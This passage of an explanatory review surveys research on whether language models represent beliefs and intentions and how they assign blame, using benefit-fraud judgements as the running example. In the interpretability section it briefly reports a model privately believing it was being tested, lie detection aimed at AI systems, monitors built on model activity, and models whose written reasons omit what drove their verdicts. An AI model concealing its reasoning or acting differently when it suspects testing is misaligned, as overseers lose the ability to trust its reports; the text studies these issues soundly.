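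Familiarity therefore inflates scores but can't fully explain them, because the models still answered correctly on most of the new stories. Strachan and colleagues also found evidence of this, since GPT-4 did about as well on their new stories as on the published ones.

Memorisation is only one of the things that can go wrong. Getachew and Saparov gave models stories with 100 events and asked where one character thinks a second character thinks a third is. They also asked where the third character went when all three were together, which depends on the same events but doesn't involve beliefs. Every model did worse on the belief question, so the length of the stories can't be the whole problem. GPT-5.4 scored only nine percentage points higher than GPT-4 on the belief question, despite being two years newer.

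### Do small changes break them?

Ullman's transparent-bag test suggested that models' success depends on irrelevant wording or on ignoring relevant details. Strachan and colleagues repeated tests of this kind and found that the GPT models did badly. But the researchers also gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed half of them. Some failures may have come from overlooking what transparency means, which is a mistake about physics rather than minds.

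A few failures on altered stories don't show that a model lacks theory of mind, since people fail some too. How often and how unpredictably it fails still matters. Slater and colleagues set their tasks in five places, including a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. GPT-5's pass rate typically varied by about five percentage points across these settings, compared with about one for people. But paraphrasing Getachew and Saparov's stories made little difference to GPT-4 in most cases.

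Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which the accuracy of models such as o3 tended to fall as their reasoning got longer. This is a problem for using such a model as a judge, because two claimants who made the same honest mistake should get the same verdict, even if one works in a hotel and the other on a military base, or if the model reasons for longer about one of them.

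### Do tests for people suit machines?

A test can be informative about children but not about machines. Children fail the Maxi test partly because they have to set aside their own knowledge of where the chocolate is. Strachan and colleagues point out that a model might have no perspective of its own to set aside, in which case the test would leave out the part that people find hard. Riemer and colleagues add that we normally assume people who can predict what an opponent will do will act on the prediction. The Llama-2 results show that we can't safely assume this about a model.

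A model's score on a false-belief test shouldn't be read as a mental age, because getting the story right doesn't show that GPT-4 has the other social abilities of a seven-year-old or that it reached the answer in the same way. But a model can track someone's beliefs without reasoning as people do, and researchers can test for this in games and simulated buildings instead of using tests designed for children. Finding out whether the model reaches its answers by representing other minds requires experiments on its internal activity.

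### What has been measured for intention

Most of these tests are about belief. Maxi's intention to get the chocolate is never in doubt, and the only question is where he thinks it is. Belief still matters for moral judgement, as Cushman's experiments showed. But a claimant could know exactly what the box meant and still type 900 by accident, so establishing what they knew doesn't establish what they were trying to do.

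Yadav and colleagues measured intention separately. They gave models part of a conversation and asked them to pick which of four descriptions best matched a speaker's intention. Gemini 3 Pro was right 98.0% of the time and GPT-5 96.1%, while the much smaller Llama 8B scored 35.1%. However, GPT-4o wrote the options, and professional reviewers only checked them. Ordinary participants who answered a sample of the questions about all six kinds of mental state scored between 24% and 32%, close to what guessing would give. The researchers attribute these scores to lapses of concentration over long, specialised dialogues. With human scores this low, the comparison can't show that models identify intentions better than attentive people do.

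Getachew and Saparov got a less encouraging result from stories that require reasoning about a character's goals, which were the hardest of their four kinds of theory-of-mind task for every model. Slater and colleagues say their results do not show how models would handle desires or intentions. The opponents in Sohail and colleagues' games were programs, so GPT-5's success shows that it can anticipate a strategy, not that it can infer a person's intentions.

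Strange stories do include lies, but the narrator tells the reader what is true, and nobody does that for an investigator looking at a benefits form. The best model for a test of the investigator's situation is probably Strachan and colleagues' set of stories, each written in three versions. A small change to the remark altered what the speaker was likely to have known, and this changed the correct answer. A similar test of intention would keep the claimant's knowledge the same and change only what they were trying to achieve.

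## Whether models hold internal representations of other people's minds

Researchers test whether a model that answers correctly about Maxi's chocolate internally represents where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. They record the model's internal activity between the story and the answer, then interfere with that activity.

### What makes an internal state a representation

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for deciding whether a model's internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing.

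Suppose a fraud detector bases its verdicts on an internal number that is usually high for cheats and low for honest claimants. If a cheat plants a message that makes them look confused, the number should fall and lead the detector to wrongly clear them.

Philosophers have some trouble explaining how an internal representation can be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares the way an internal state carries information to the way smoke carries information about fire. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict version, nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there is one, so a state that merely carried information could never misrepresent. On a looser version, the state only has to make something more likely to be true, so it could wrongly indicate that a cheat is honest.

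*Representation in large language models* rejects the third criterion, misrepresentation, arguing that it doesn't explain a system's failures by itself. It also objects that Harding ties each representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. That restriction is useful for judging people, because a model might use information about a claimant's beliefs when asked what the claimant believed but ignore it when asked what penalty the claimant deserves.

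### Probes and interventions

A model's activity at any point in a text is a long list of numbers. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many texts, record these lists, and train a separate classifier to predict some property of the text from them, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes. A common choice is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the recorded activity, p is the probability that the property is present, and b is a constant. The probe learns w, which contains a weight for each number in x. The term w·x is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. For example, if x were only two numbers, (2, 1), with w = (1.5, −1) and b = 0, then w·x would be 2 and the probe would give a probability of 88%.

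A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information, or even that it represents Maxi's belief. The model's internal activity contains the words of the story in some form, so a complex enough probe could compute Maxi's belief from them even if the model had not. This is one reason to use simple probes. Even a simple probe, though, may detect something that merely accompanies the belief in the stories used to train it.

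To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the model's activity and see how it answers. In steering, they shift the activity along the direction the probe found. For example, subtracting w once from (2, 1) gives (0.5, 2), and the probe's probability drops to 22%. Steering necessarily changes the probe's reading, so researchers check whether the model's answer changes too. In patching, they copy activity from a run on one story into a run on another.

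*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes an early success with two older models, BART and T5. Probes read the condition of objects in text adventures and laboratory instructions with up to 97% accuracy, including conditions that the text implied but didn't mention. The researchers then changed the models' internal representation of a beaker from full to empty, or the reverse, and the models produced actions that suited the new state.

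### A barista's mistaken belief

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) applied these methods to beliefs. In one of the paper's stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story ends with a statement, such as "The pitcher contains almond milk." The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

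They did this separately for each attention head in Mistral-7B, a small model. Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another. A head that encodes only what is in the pitcher will predict Noor's belief correctly when she sees the swap and incorrectly when she doesn't, which is no better than chance. Most heads performed at that level. But a group in the middle layers predicted her belief with over 80% accuracy, and some heads carried enough information to determine both what was true and what she believed.

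Mistral's answers were much less accurate than its probes. When a character's belief was false, Mistral chose the correct option out of two only 33% of the time. Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads in a direction that made "the character believes this" more likely and "this is true" less likely. The table gives the percentage of questions about characters' beliefs that each model answered correctly.

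| Model | Belief is true | Belief is false | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unaltered | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, pushed in a random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, unaltered | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, pushed in a random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Random steering made little difference, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the models in general. Mistral's improvement is real, since it got both versions of a story right nearly twice as often. Steering mostly made DeepSeek more likely to say that a character was mistaken, rather than better at telling which characters were. It did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, and the share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed.

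Pushing Mistral only towards the character's belief also didn't improve its performance. It improved only when the researchers weakened the signal for what was really in the pitcher, which Zhu and colleagues suggest had been drowning out the signal for the character's belief. Strachan and colleagues had wondered whether a machine has any view of its own to set aside. Mistral apparently did but failed to set it aside, much like a three-year-old pointing to the green cupboard.

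The direction also worked on another kind of question. Applying a direction found using questions about what characters believe to questions about what they will do raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories from 30% to 40%. A direction found specifically for questions about actions raised it to 41%.

### Models that also take images

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, tried the same approach on models that process both text and images. Their test, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos, with written descriptions, of two characters moving between three rooms on a grid. One character can see what the other does only if the door is open. Twelve human participants, given both the video and the text, were almost always right. GPT-4o got every closed-door question about a character's belief right but only 6.2% of the open-door ones, as if its default answer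 were that the character held a false belief.

Probes on two smaller models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, found many attention heads that separated correct from incorrect accounts of a character's belief. Without steering, LLaVA was right about both versions of a story only 0.8% of the time. It got exactly one version right in about 94% of pairs, as a model would if it ignored the door. With steering, the door began to affect its answers and it got both versions right in 22% of pairs, but random guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

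Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 26.6% to 60.4% with the door open and stayed at about 97% with the door closed. Li and colleagues report that the model got both right in 31.2% of pairs, but the other two figures imply at least 57.8%, so the three figures can't all be correct. The experiment supports the view that these models use information about what a character can see, though it is harder to say how well they use it.

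### How a model looks up who saw what

A steering direction affects the answer without showing how the model reaches it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to trace the whole process, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". If Bob and Carla can't see each other, it should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B was right about 95% of the time on such stories. Many smaller models failed the task, including Llama-2-7B, which scored about 1%.

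The researchers proposed that the model does the following:

1. It tags each character, container and drink by its order in the story, so that Carla is the second character and coffee the second drink.
2. It stores the tags for Carla and the cup at the place in the story where coffee is mentioned.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it looks back for the place with matching tags and retrieves "second drink".
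4. It looks back again to find which word was the second drink, and answers "coffee".

To test the last two steps, they wrote a second story in which Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea. They ran the model on both stories, then copied its activity just before the answer from the second run into the first. When they copied it from layers after the 56th, the model answered "tea", because the second run had already retrieved the word by then. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activity must have represented something like "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. It is hard to see how a model that merely associated Carla with coffee or tea would produce this.

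Some stories add that Bob can see what Carla does, so he should know about the coffee. When the researchers copied the model's activity for that sentence into a story where Bob couldn't see her, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink, as long as the activity came from layers 10 to 23. From layer 31 onwards, they got the same change by copying the activity for the question. In between, they had to copy both, which suggests that the model uses these layers to connect what it read about Bob's view to the question about his belief. They aren't sure exactly what it retrieves about Carla there.

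This is much better evidence that the model uses the representation than a probe could provide. It also bears on Harding's third criterion, since putting the wrong tag into the model produced a predictable wrong answer. The mechanism doesn't rely on memorised answers, because it works with different combinations of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 drinks.

However, characters in these stories always have either a correct belief about a drink or no belief about it. The prompt also states the rules, including that characters form beliefs only about what they do or can observe. Prakash and colleagues did find the mechanism in BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story, where characters do have false beliefs. They chose models that could already do the task and analysed stories those models had answered correctly, so the results are less informative about why models fail.

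A sceptic could also say that most of this is just keeping track of details, since the same tags would help the model answer who poured the coffee, which has nothing to do with minds. It is relevant to belief because the answer about Bob depends on what Bob could see. The model seems to work out his belief from these pieces when asked, instead of storing it in advance. That still counts as representing his belief by Harding's criteria, and a caseworker may do much the same when asked about a claimant's beliefs for the first time.

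### Fine-tuning and the chairman

Knobe found that people's judgements of whether someone acted intentionally depend on whether the side effect was harmful or helpful. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tests for the same pattern in models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one of its 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. In half the scenarios, the side effect is good instead. Each model rated 283 times how intentional the effect was, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the average rating for harmful effects minus the average for helpful ones.

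| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The gap was 3.15 among 22 people who rated 20 of the same scenarios, and 6.07 in a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

To remove the gap, Raimondi and colleagues ran each scenario through both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model. They copied the pretrained version's activity at one layer into the fine-tuned version, then ran the remaining layers. At the layer where this worked best, the gap almost disappeared. They conclude that the bias is located in a small set of middle to late layers.

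That conclusion is too strong. The activity at a layer includes the results of all the layers before it, so patching one layer also removes the effects of fine-tuning on earlier layers. The experiment shows that the later layers don't create the asymmetry from the pretrained model's activity alone, but it doesn't show that one layer contains it. Patching also undid some other effects of fine-tuning. The patched models' average scores on four general tests fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points, but Mistral's score on a truthfulness test fell from 56% to 46%, close to the pretrained model's 43%.

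It isn't clear that the patched models judge intention any better. Pretrained Mistral rated both kinds of side effect about 3.6 on average. It may have judged them even-handedly, or it may hardly have responded to the person's state of mind at all. Scenarios in which someone plainly meant the result, or plainly caused it by accident, would help distinguish these possibilities, but the test had none. If Holton is right that the asymmetry in people's judgements is sensible, fine-tuning taught the models something about the word "intentionally" and patching removed it.

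A model's rating of how intentional an act was depends on more than what the person knew and wanted. An agency that asked a model whether a claimant "intentionally" caused an overpayment could get a different answer after the developer fine-tuned the model again, even if the claimant's file hadn't changed.

### Representations of intention

None of these experiments read a character's goal from the model's internal activity. Noor wants to make a cappuccino with oat milk in both versions of her story, and only what she sees changes. Zhu and colleagues traced which words most affected the heads that carried her belief, and these included the words describing what she wanted and what she did first. Information about her goal therefore reaches those heads, but a probe trained on her belief can't show whether the model would distinguish that goal from a different one.

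The probes in *They Infer What You Meant* come closer to the case of the cheating claimant, but they detect the wishes of users who weren't hiding anything. The lie detection mentioned in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* is about catching an AI system that lies. Elaborate maps of a model's internal concepts generally did no better at this than simpler methods. Even a reliable detector of that kind wouldn't show whether the model represents a claimant as lying.

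To study intention, researchers could adapt the methods used for belief. They could write pairs of stories in which a claimant knows that the box means earnings before tax and types 900, in one story by mistake and in the other to get more money. A probe trained on some of these pairs would have to work on new ones set elsewhere, such as in a tax office or an insurance company. The researchers would then copy the relevant activity from the dishonest story into the honest one. If the model represents intention, its answer about what the claimant was trying to do should change, while its answer about what the claimant knew should stay the same. If the researchers didn't check the second answer, they could mistake a representation of belief for one of intention.

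### Turning activity into text

A probe can find only what someone has trained it to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool without this restriction, developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The tool uses two copies of the model under study. One is trained to turn a piece of the model's activity into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original, so the description has to carry much of the same information.

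On three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They included facts about users that the model had inferred from context, such as their occupation, and showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. A related tool, the Jacobian lens, picks out individual concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that is better at finding the unstated steps in a model's reasoning, but they call the result preliminary.

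Such a tool might produce the words "claimant is hiding income" while a model reads a case file. That would be evidence of how the model represents the claimant, but not proof. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activity, not for being true or even readable, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. As with a probe, the description may also reflect information that the model contains but doesn't use. To test for this, researchers could change "hiding income" to "misread the form", use the second copy to turn the new description back into activity, put that activity into the model and see whether the verdict changes.

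Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, that Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims mainly for a complete account of how models work, which has turned out to be very hard. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Translating models' internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. But the team doesn't think these tools are reliable enough yet to serve as the main safeguard.

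The change happened partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. A model's written reasons for calling a claimant dishonest could therefore leave out what actually led to that judgement, and the tools that might recover it can also be wrong.

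## How language models weigh intent when they judge people

A model could represent a claimant's intention correctly and still give it the wrong weight in a verdict, as the patients with frontal brain damage did when they judged failed attempts leniently. Researchers test how models weigh intent by giving them stories like those psychologists use and comparing their ratings with people's. Human ratings are an imperfect standard, because people's view of Peter Garmess's negligence depended on whom he had killed. A model that disagreed with them about his negligence might be right.

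### Early comparisons with people

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive-science papers and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. In one story, a teenager is about to accidentally set off a charge that would bring a skyscraper down on a crowd. An explosives expert can prevent this only by dropping a cinder block on the teenager's head, which 72% of people considered permissible. The researchers sorted the answers into yes, no and ambiguous. On the 62 moral stories, GPT-4's category matched people's 41.9% of the time, the best result of any model but not far above the one-third expected from guessing. Newer models generally agreed with people more, but they gave quite different weights to the factors the stories varied, such as whether a death was a means or a side effect.

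Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments with four models, running each model about 100 times per experiment. In Knobe's story of the chairman, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always answered that he harmed the environment intentionally in one version and helped it unintentionally in the other. People lean the same way but don't all agree. Knobe tested only 39 people per version, in a Manhattan park, but *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for his second story, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, where 77% of people called the harmful effect intentional and 30% said the same of the helpful one.

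Another of the eight experiments came closer to testing motive. A dying woman asks a doctor whether her son is well, and the doctor knows he has just been killed. In one version, the doctor wants to lie because he is busy and can't be bothered to comfort her, although she would want the truth. In another, she has less than an hour to live and he wants her to die in peace. Most people called the first lie forbidden and the second permissible. Across nine such cases, GPT-4's average answers correlated with people's at 0.96. It therefore responded appropriately when the doctor's reason changed, though the woman's situation changed too.

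In six of those nine cases, GPT-4 gave the same answer on every run, while 10% to 40% of people disagreed with the majority. Running a model 100 times is therefore not much like consulting 100 caseworkers, several of whom would probably disagree with the majority about a claimant.

### Grading responsibility and blame

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. In one of their stories, a general running an artillery exercise lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to hit. Workers are cleaning inside building A. The general doesn't know this, but the platoon leader and the soldier who fires do. The leader picks building A, and the strike injures the workers. A model has to grade each man's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none.

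Two psychology experts supplied the correct answers. They agreed on 86.8% of the questions, and the researchers kept only those 7,639. Grok-4.3 did best of the 32 models tested, but it gave exactly the experts' grade only 58% of the time. That is well below the experts' rate of agreement, even though the models weren't tested on the questions that divided the experts.

Most models were worse at grading blame than responsibility, but better at ranking the people in a story by blame than by responsibility. They could often tell who deserved more blame, but not how much. An agency might therefore get a useful answer about which of two claimants was more culpable, but it would often set the wrong penalty if it relied on the models' grades.

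Yu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five small models. Using simple probes, they could detect whether a character had acted intentionally, with close to 90% accuracy in the better models. They then strengthened or weakened this signal partway through each model's processing. In all five models, the verdict became harsher or more lenient as expected on more than half of the questions, which didn't happen when they shifted the activity in a random direction. So these models use information about intention when they assign blame.

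However, Yu and colleagues count an act as intentional if the person performed it deliberately, whatever result they were aiming at. None of the study's five factors covers what a person was trying to achieve. Both benefit claimants typed 900 deliberately, so both acts would count as intentional. The difference between them would appear under foreknowledge, which covers whether a person knew or should have known what would happen. The probes detected foreknowledge less reliably. Changing it affected judgements of both responsibility and blame in the Llama models, but only responsibility in the Qwen models.

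### Ignorance and failed attempts

People usually excuse someone who causes harm without knowing it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) examines whether models do the same for patients who damage their own health. In the study's scenario, two patients need the same donated kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy history, while patient B used to drink heavily, take drugs or smoke. In one version, B knew this could cause kidney failure. In another, B didn't know but could easily have found out. In a third, B didn't know and couldn't easily have found out.

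The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared them with people from an earlier study. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement about patient B | Models, B knew | Models, B had no easy access | Largest difference between versions among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the behaviour | 6.38 | 3.87 | 0.03 |
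| Responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| At fault for not getting the kidney | 3.82 | 1.45 | 0.61 |

The models excused ignorance far more than people did. They also excused patients who had been wrongly told there was no risk, and it made little difference whether a person or an AI system had given the advice. But they judged patients who could easily have found out about the risk (negligence, in legal terms) much like those who knew about it (recklessness).

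The models' leniency is hard to fault. Belief was the strongest influence on judgements of wrongness in Cushman's experiments, so the models resembled Cushman's participants more than the people in the kidney study did. If someone can be culpable only for risks they knew about or could have discovered, the people in the kidney study were wrong to hold the uninformed patient almost as responsible as the informed one.

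Neither of these studies includes a failed attempt. Every story in Yu and colleagues' test ends in harm, and patient B is always ill. A model could do well on both by blaming anyone who knowingly caused a bad result, yet still clear Grace if the powder she thought was poison turned out to be sugar. It might also clear a claimant who lied on the form if the agency caught the false figure before paying. Researchers could test for this by giving models all four versions of the coffee story in a new setting, so that having the original in their training data wouldn't help.

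Matching people exactly wouldn't be the right target in that test either. When Jenny tried and failed to burn her partner, people blamed her less if the partner happened to burn a hand on something else. A model that ignored the unrelated burn would agree with people less but judge Jenny more consistently.

### Responsible, but not denied a kidney

Hosseini and colleagues then asked who should get the kidney. Of the human participants, 67.6% chose patient A, and most of the rest wanted to decide at random. The models picked random selection 82.6% of the time. They also tended to agree that deciding based on B's behaviour would be unfair, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

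Yet in a separate set of stories, models and people gave almost identical ratings of whether the patient was responsible for the unhealthy behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models judge responsibility much as people do but refuse to act on it. But part of the difference appears before the allocation, in judgements of whether the patient deserved the consequences of drinking. In the kidney stories that varied B's knowledge, models gave an average rating of 2.9 out of 7 for whether B was at fault for going without, while people gave 4.8.

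The models didn't all behave this way. Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to A, while GPT-5.4-mini gave it to B about a fifth of the time. Random choices fell from 83% to 64% when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation. Extended reasoning tended to raise the models' ratings of responsibility, but also made them slightly more likely to choose at random.

There is no consensus that past behaviour should affect who gets a kidney, so refusing to use it isn't a sign of incompetence. In practice, though, a model's rating of culpability may not predict the consequence it recommends, so an agency that checked only the ratings could find them sensible and then get penalties it didn't expect. That might happen less in legal cases, where responsibility normally carries a penalty, but Hosseini and colleagues didn't test any.

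### The whistleblower's motives

Models can also agree with people about someone's character while disagreeing about why that person acted. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a hospital where Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for services patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Bauer keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or a national newspaper.

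The human ratings came from an earlier study with two samples. In one, 125 people read the story as a recent event in their own team, and in the other, 742 read it as something they had heard about some time later. Everyone rated Bauer from 1 to 6 on 16 character traits and 12 possible motives in four groups: duty, helping others, self-interest and hostility towards a colleague. Wu and Dreher put the same questions to five models. Each model answered 200 times for every combination of ending and framing, playing a respondent of a given age, gender and student status.

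On character ratings alone, the models did well. Their average ratings for the four endings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the 125 people, and at 0.75 to 0.94 with those of the 742. But a correlation over four averages can be high even when a model barely distinguishes between two of the endings. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 against the 125 people, although it rated Bauer 4.09 for staying silent and 4.08 for going to the newspaper.

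The next table shows how much the average ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud by any route instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the sample of 125.

| Rating of Bauer | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
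| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People thought a Bauer who reported the fraud was more dutiful, had a better character and was somewhat more hostile than one who didn't, but was no more eager to help others. Every model rated the Bauer who reported it as more eager to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. On average across the study, the models rated helpful motives 1.13 points higher than people did and hostile motives 1.07 points lower.

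Perceived hostility was also more weakly linked to the models' ratings of Bauer's character than to people's. Among people, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, with the other motives held constant. The link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, and the difference narrowly missed significance in the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures don't show how anyone reached a judgement. Respondents rated motives and character together, so people and models may not have inferred a motive first and then used it to judge character. The models also gave many top marks, which can weaken the measured link between two ratings. The 742 people saw less duty in Bauer than the 125 did, while the models' ratings hardly changed between the two framings. But the human samples also differed in age and recruitment, so the framing may not explain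 the difference between them. Wu and Dreher limit their findings to this story and to the model versions and prompts they used. None of the five models is among the newest, and the version of GPT-4o they used dates from August 2024.

The human ratings don't establish Bauer's motives either, because the story never explains why Bauer acted. The models seem to have judged the reporting to be right and inferred good motives from that, although Wu and Dreher leave the cause open. Inferring motives this way would be a problem in an investigation, because someone who reports a neighbour for benefit fraud may be right about the fraud and still be acting out of spite.

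### Whether written reasons explain the verdict

Wu and Dreher's models returned only numbers, but an organisation would usually want reasons too. Hosseini and colleagues collected explanations from five models as they decided who should get the kidney. In 279 cases, a model rated B highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97% of these, the explanation acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. Hosseini and colleagues take this as evidence that the models deliberately set responsibility aside. But a model would produce the same explanation if it had first settled on a random choice and then justified it.

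Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, are more suspicious of such explanations. They classified over 600 answers that 13 models gave to six moral dilemmas, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults, and each model argued in much the same way whatever the dilemma. The models' reasons mostly matched their choices, but a few models, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of rule-following. This mismatch is weaker evidence than it sounds, because other language models did the classifying and it isn't clear that a choice belongs to a stage apart from the reasons given for it.

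*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, by Zhu and Lazar (2026), is more optimistic. Philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Three leading models covered only 68 to 72% of these points when they simply discussed the dilemmas, but 84 to 89% when Zhu and Lazar had them write such lists themselves. Models evidently know more about what matters morally than their ordinary answers show. However, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%, so the list-writing task may mostly measure knowledge of the considerations that usually come up. A model can list the claimant's state of mind as a consideration even if it has no effect on the model's verdict.

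It is more informative to change one detail of the prompt, then check whether the answer changes and whether the model's reasons mention that detail. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which guilt depends on the defendant's state of mind. A man who can't pay for dinner sets fire to some waste paper in the restaurant's toilets as a diversion, and the fire chars the ceiling. A model is asked whether he is guilty of arson, and why. When told that the Stanford professor Robert Sapolsky favours the answer that the man was reckless about the damage, the model switches to that answer. An explanation that discussed only recklessness would leave out Sapolsky's opinion, which changed the answer.

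Kasat and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models' explanations misrepresented what had driven their answers. The 2025 experiments included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. People have a similar weakness. Almeida and colleagues point out that people have little access to some of their own mental processes and are often overconfident in their explanations. An official's stated reasons for disbelieving a claimant may therefore leave out what led to the decision.

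### Context, wording and emotion

Some added details are good reasons to change a moral judgement. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) had 22 models choose whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang's leader to save hostages. The researchers then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or said that the people at risk were the chooser's family. Each change typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

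In a smaller survey, 132 people shifted by similar amounts, about 8 to 12 points, but they responded most to family ties, whereas most models responded most to the benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't reliably react to the extra details as people did. Both people and models were choosing what to do rather than judging someone else, but the results suggest that an agency can't assume a model will react to new facts in a case as its caseworkers would.

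Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to short first-person statements. For example, they put "Feeling joy" before a statement about getting a pedigree puppy from a breeder instead of taking in a shelter dog. On a scale from 1 to 7, positive emotions raised Qwen3-8B's acceptability ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. People who rated such statements showed no systematic shift.

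Some of these shifts may be reasonable. One template began with "Out of" and the emotion, and someone who acts out of anger has a different motive from someone who acts out of compassion. Remorse, although a negative emotion, raised the ratings, perhaps because it suggests that the person recognises a wrong. Other shifts are harder to defend. Saim and Jiang also added the same emotion to both reasonable and unreasonable claims. For example, expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner is more reasonable on an anniversary than after cheating on him, whatever the speaker feels. In up to 20% of such comparisons, the emotion led a model to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones.

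Gender should make no difference to most verdicts. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested models from six families, including GPT, Grok and Llama, on 550 sentences, each in 27 versions that differed only in gender or pronouns. The models changed some of their verdicts about what was fair from one version to another.

Models can also miss small changes that matter a great deal. People judge campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners to be much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, but *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models rated the two about equally. The decision in a case could depend on a similar detail, such as whether a claimant read the note beside the box before or after submitting the form.

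Irrelevant factors sway people's verdicts too. Making people angry leads them to assign more blame and harsher punishment in legal cases, though the effect weakens when they know they will have to account for their decision. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3 also recommended more severe punishment when researchers steered its internal activity towards anger.

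## Automated findings of fraud in two benefit systems

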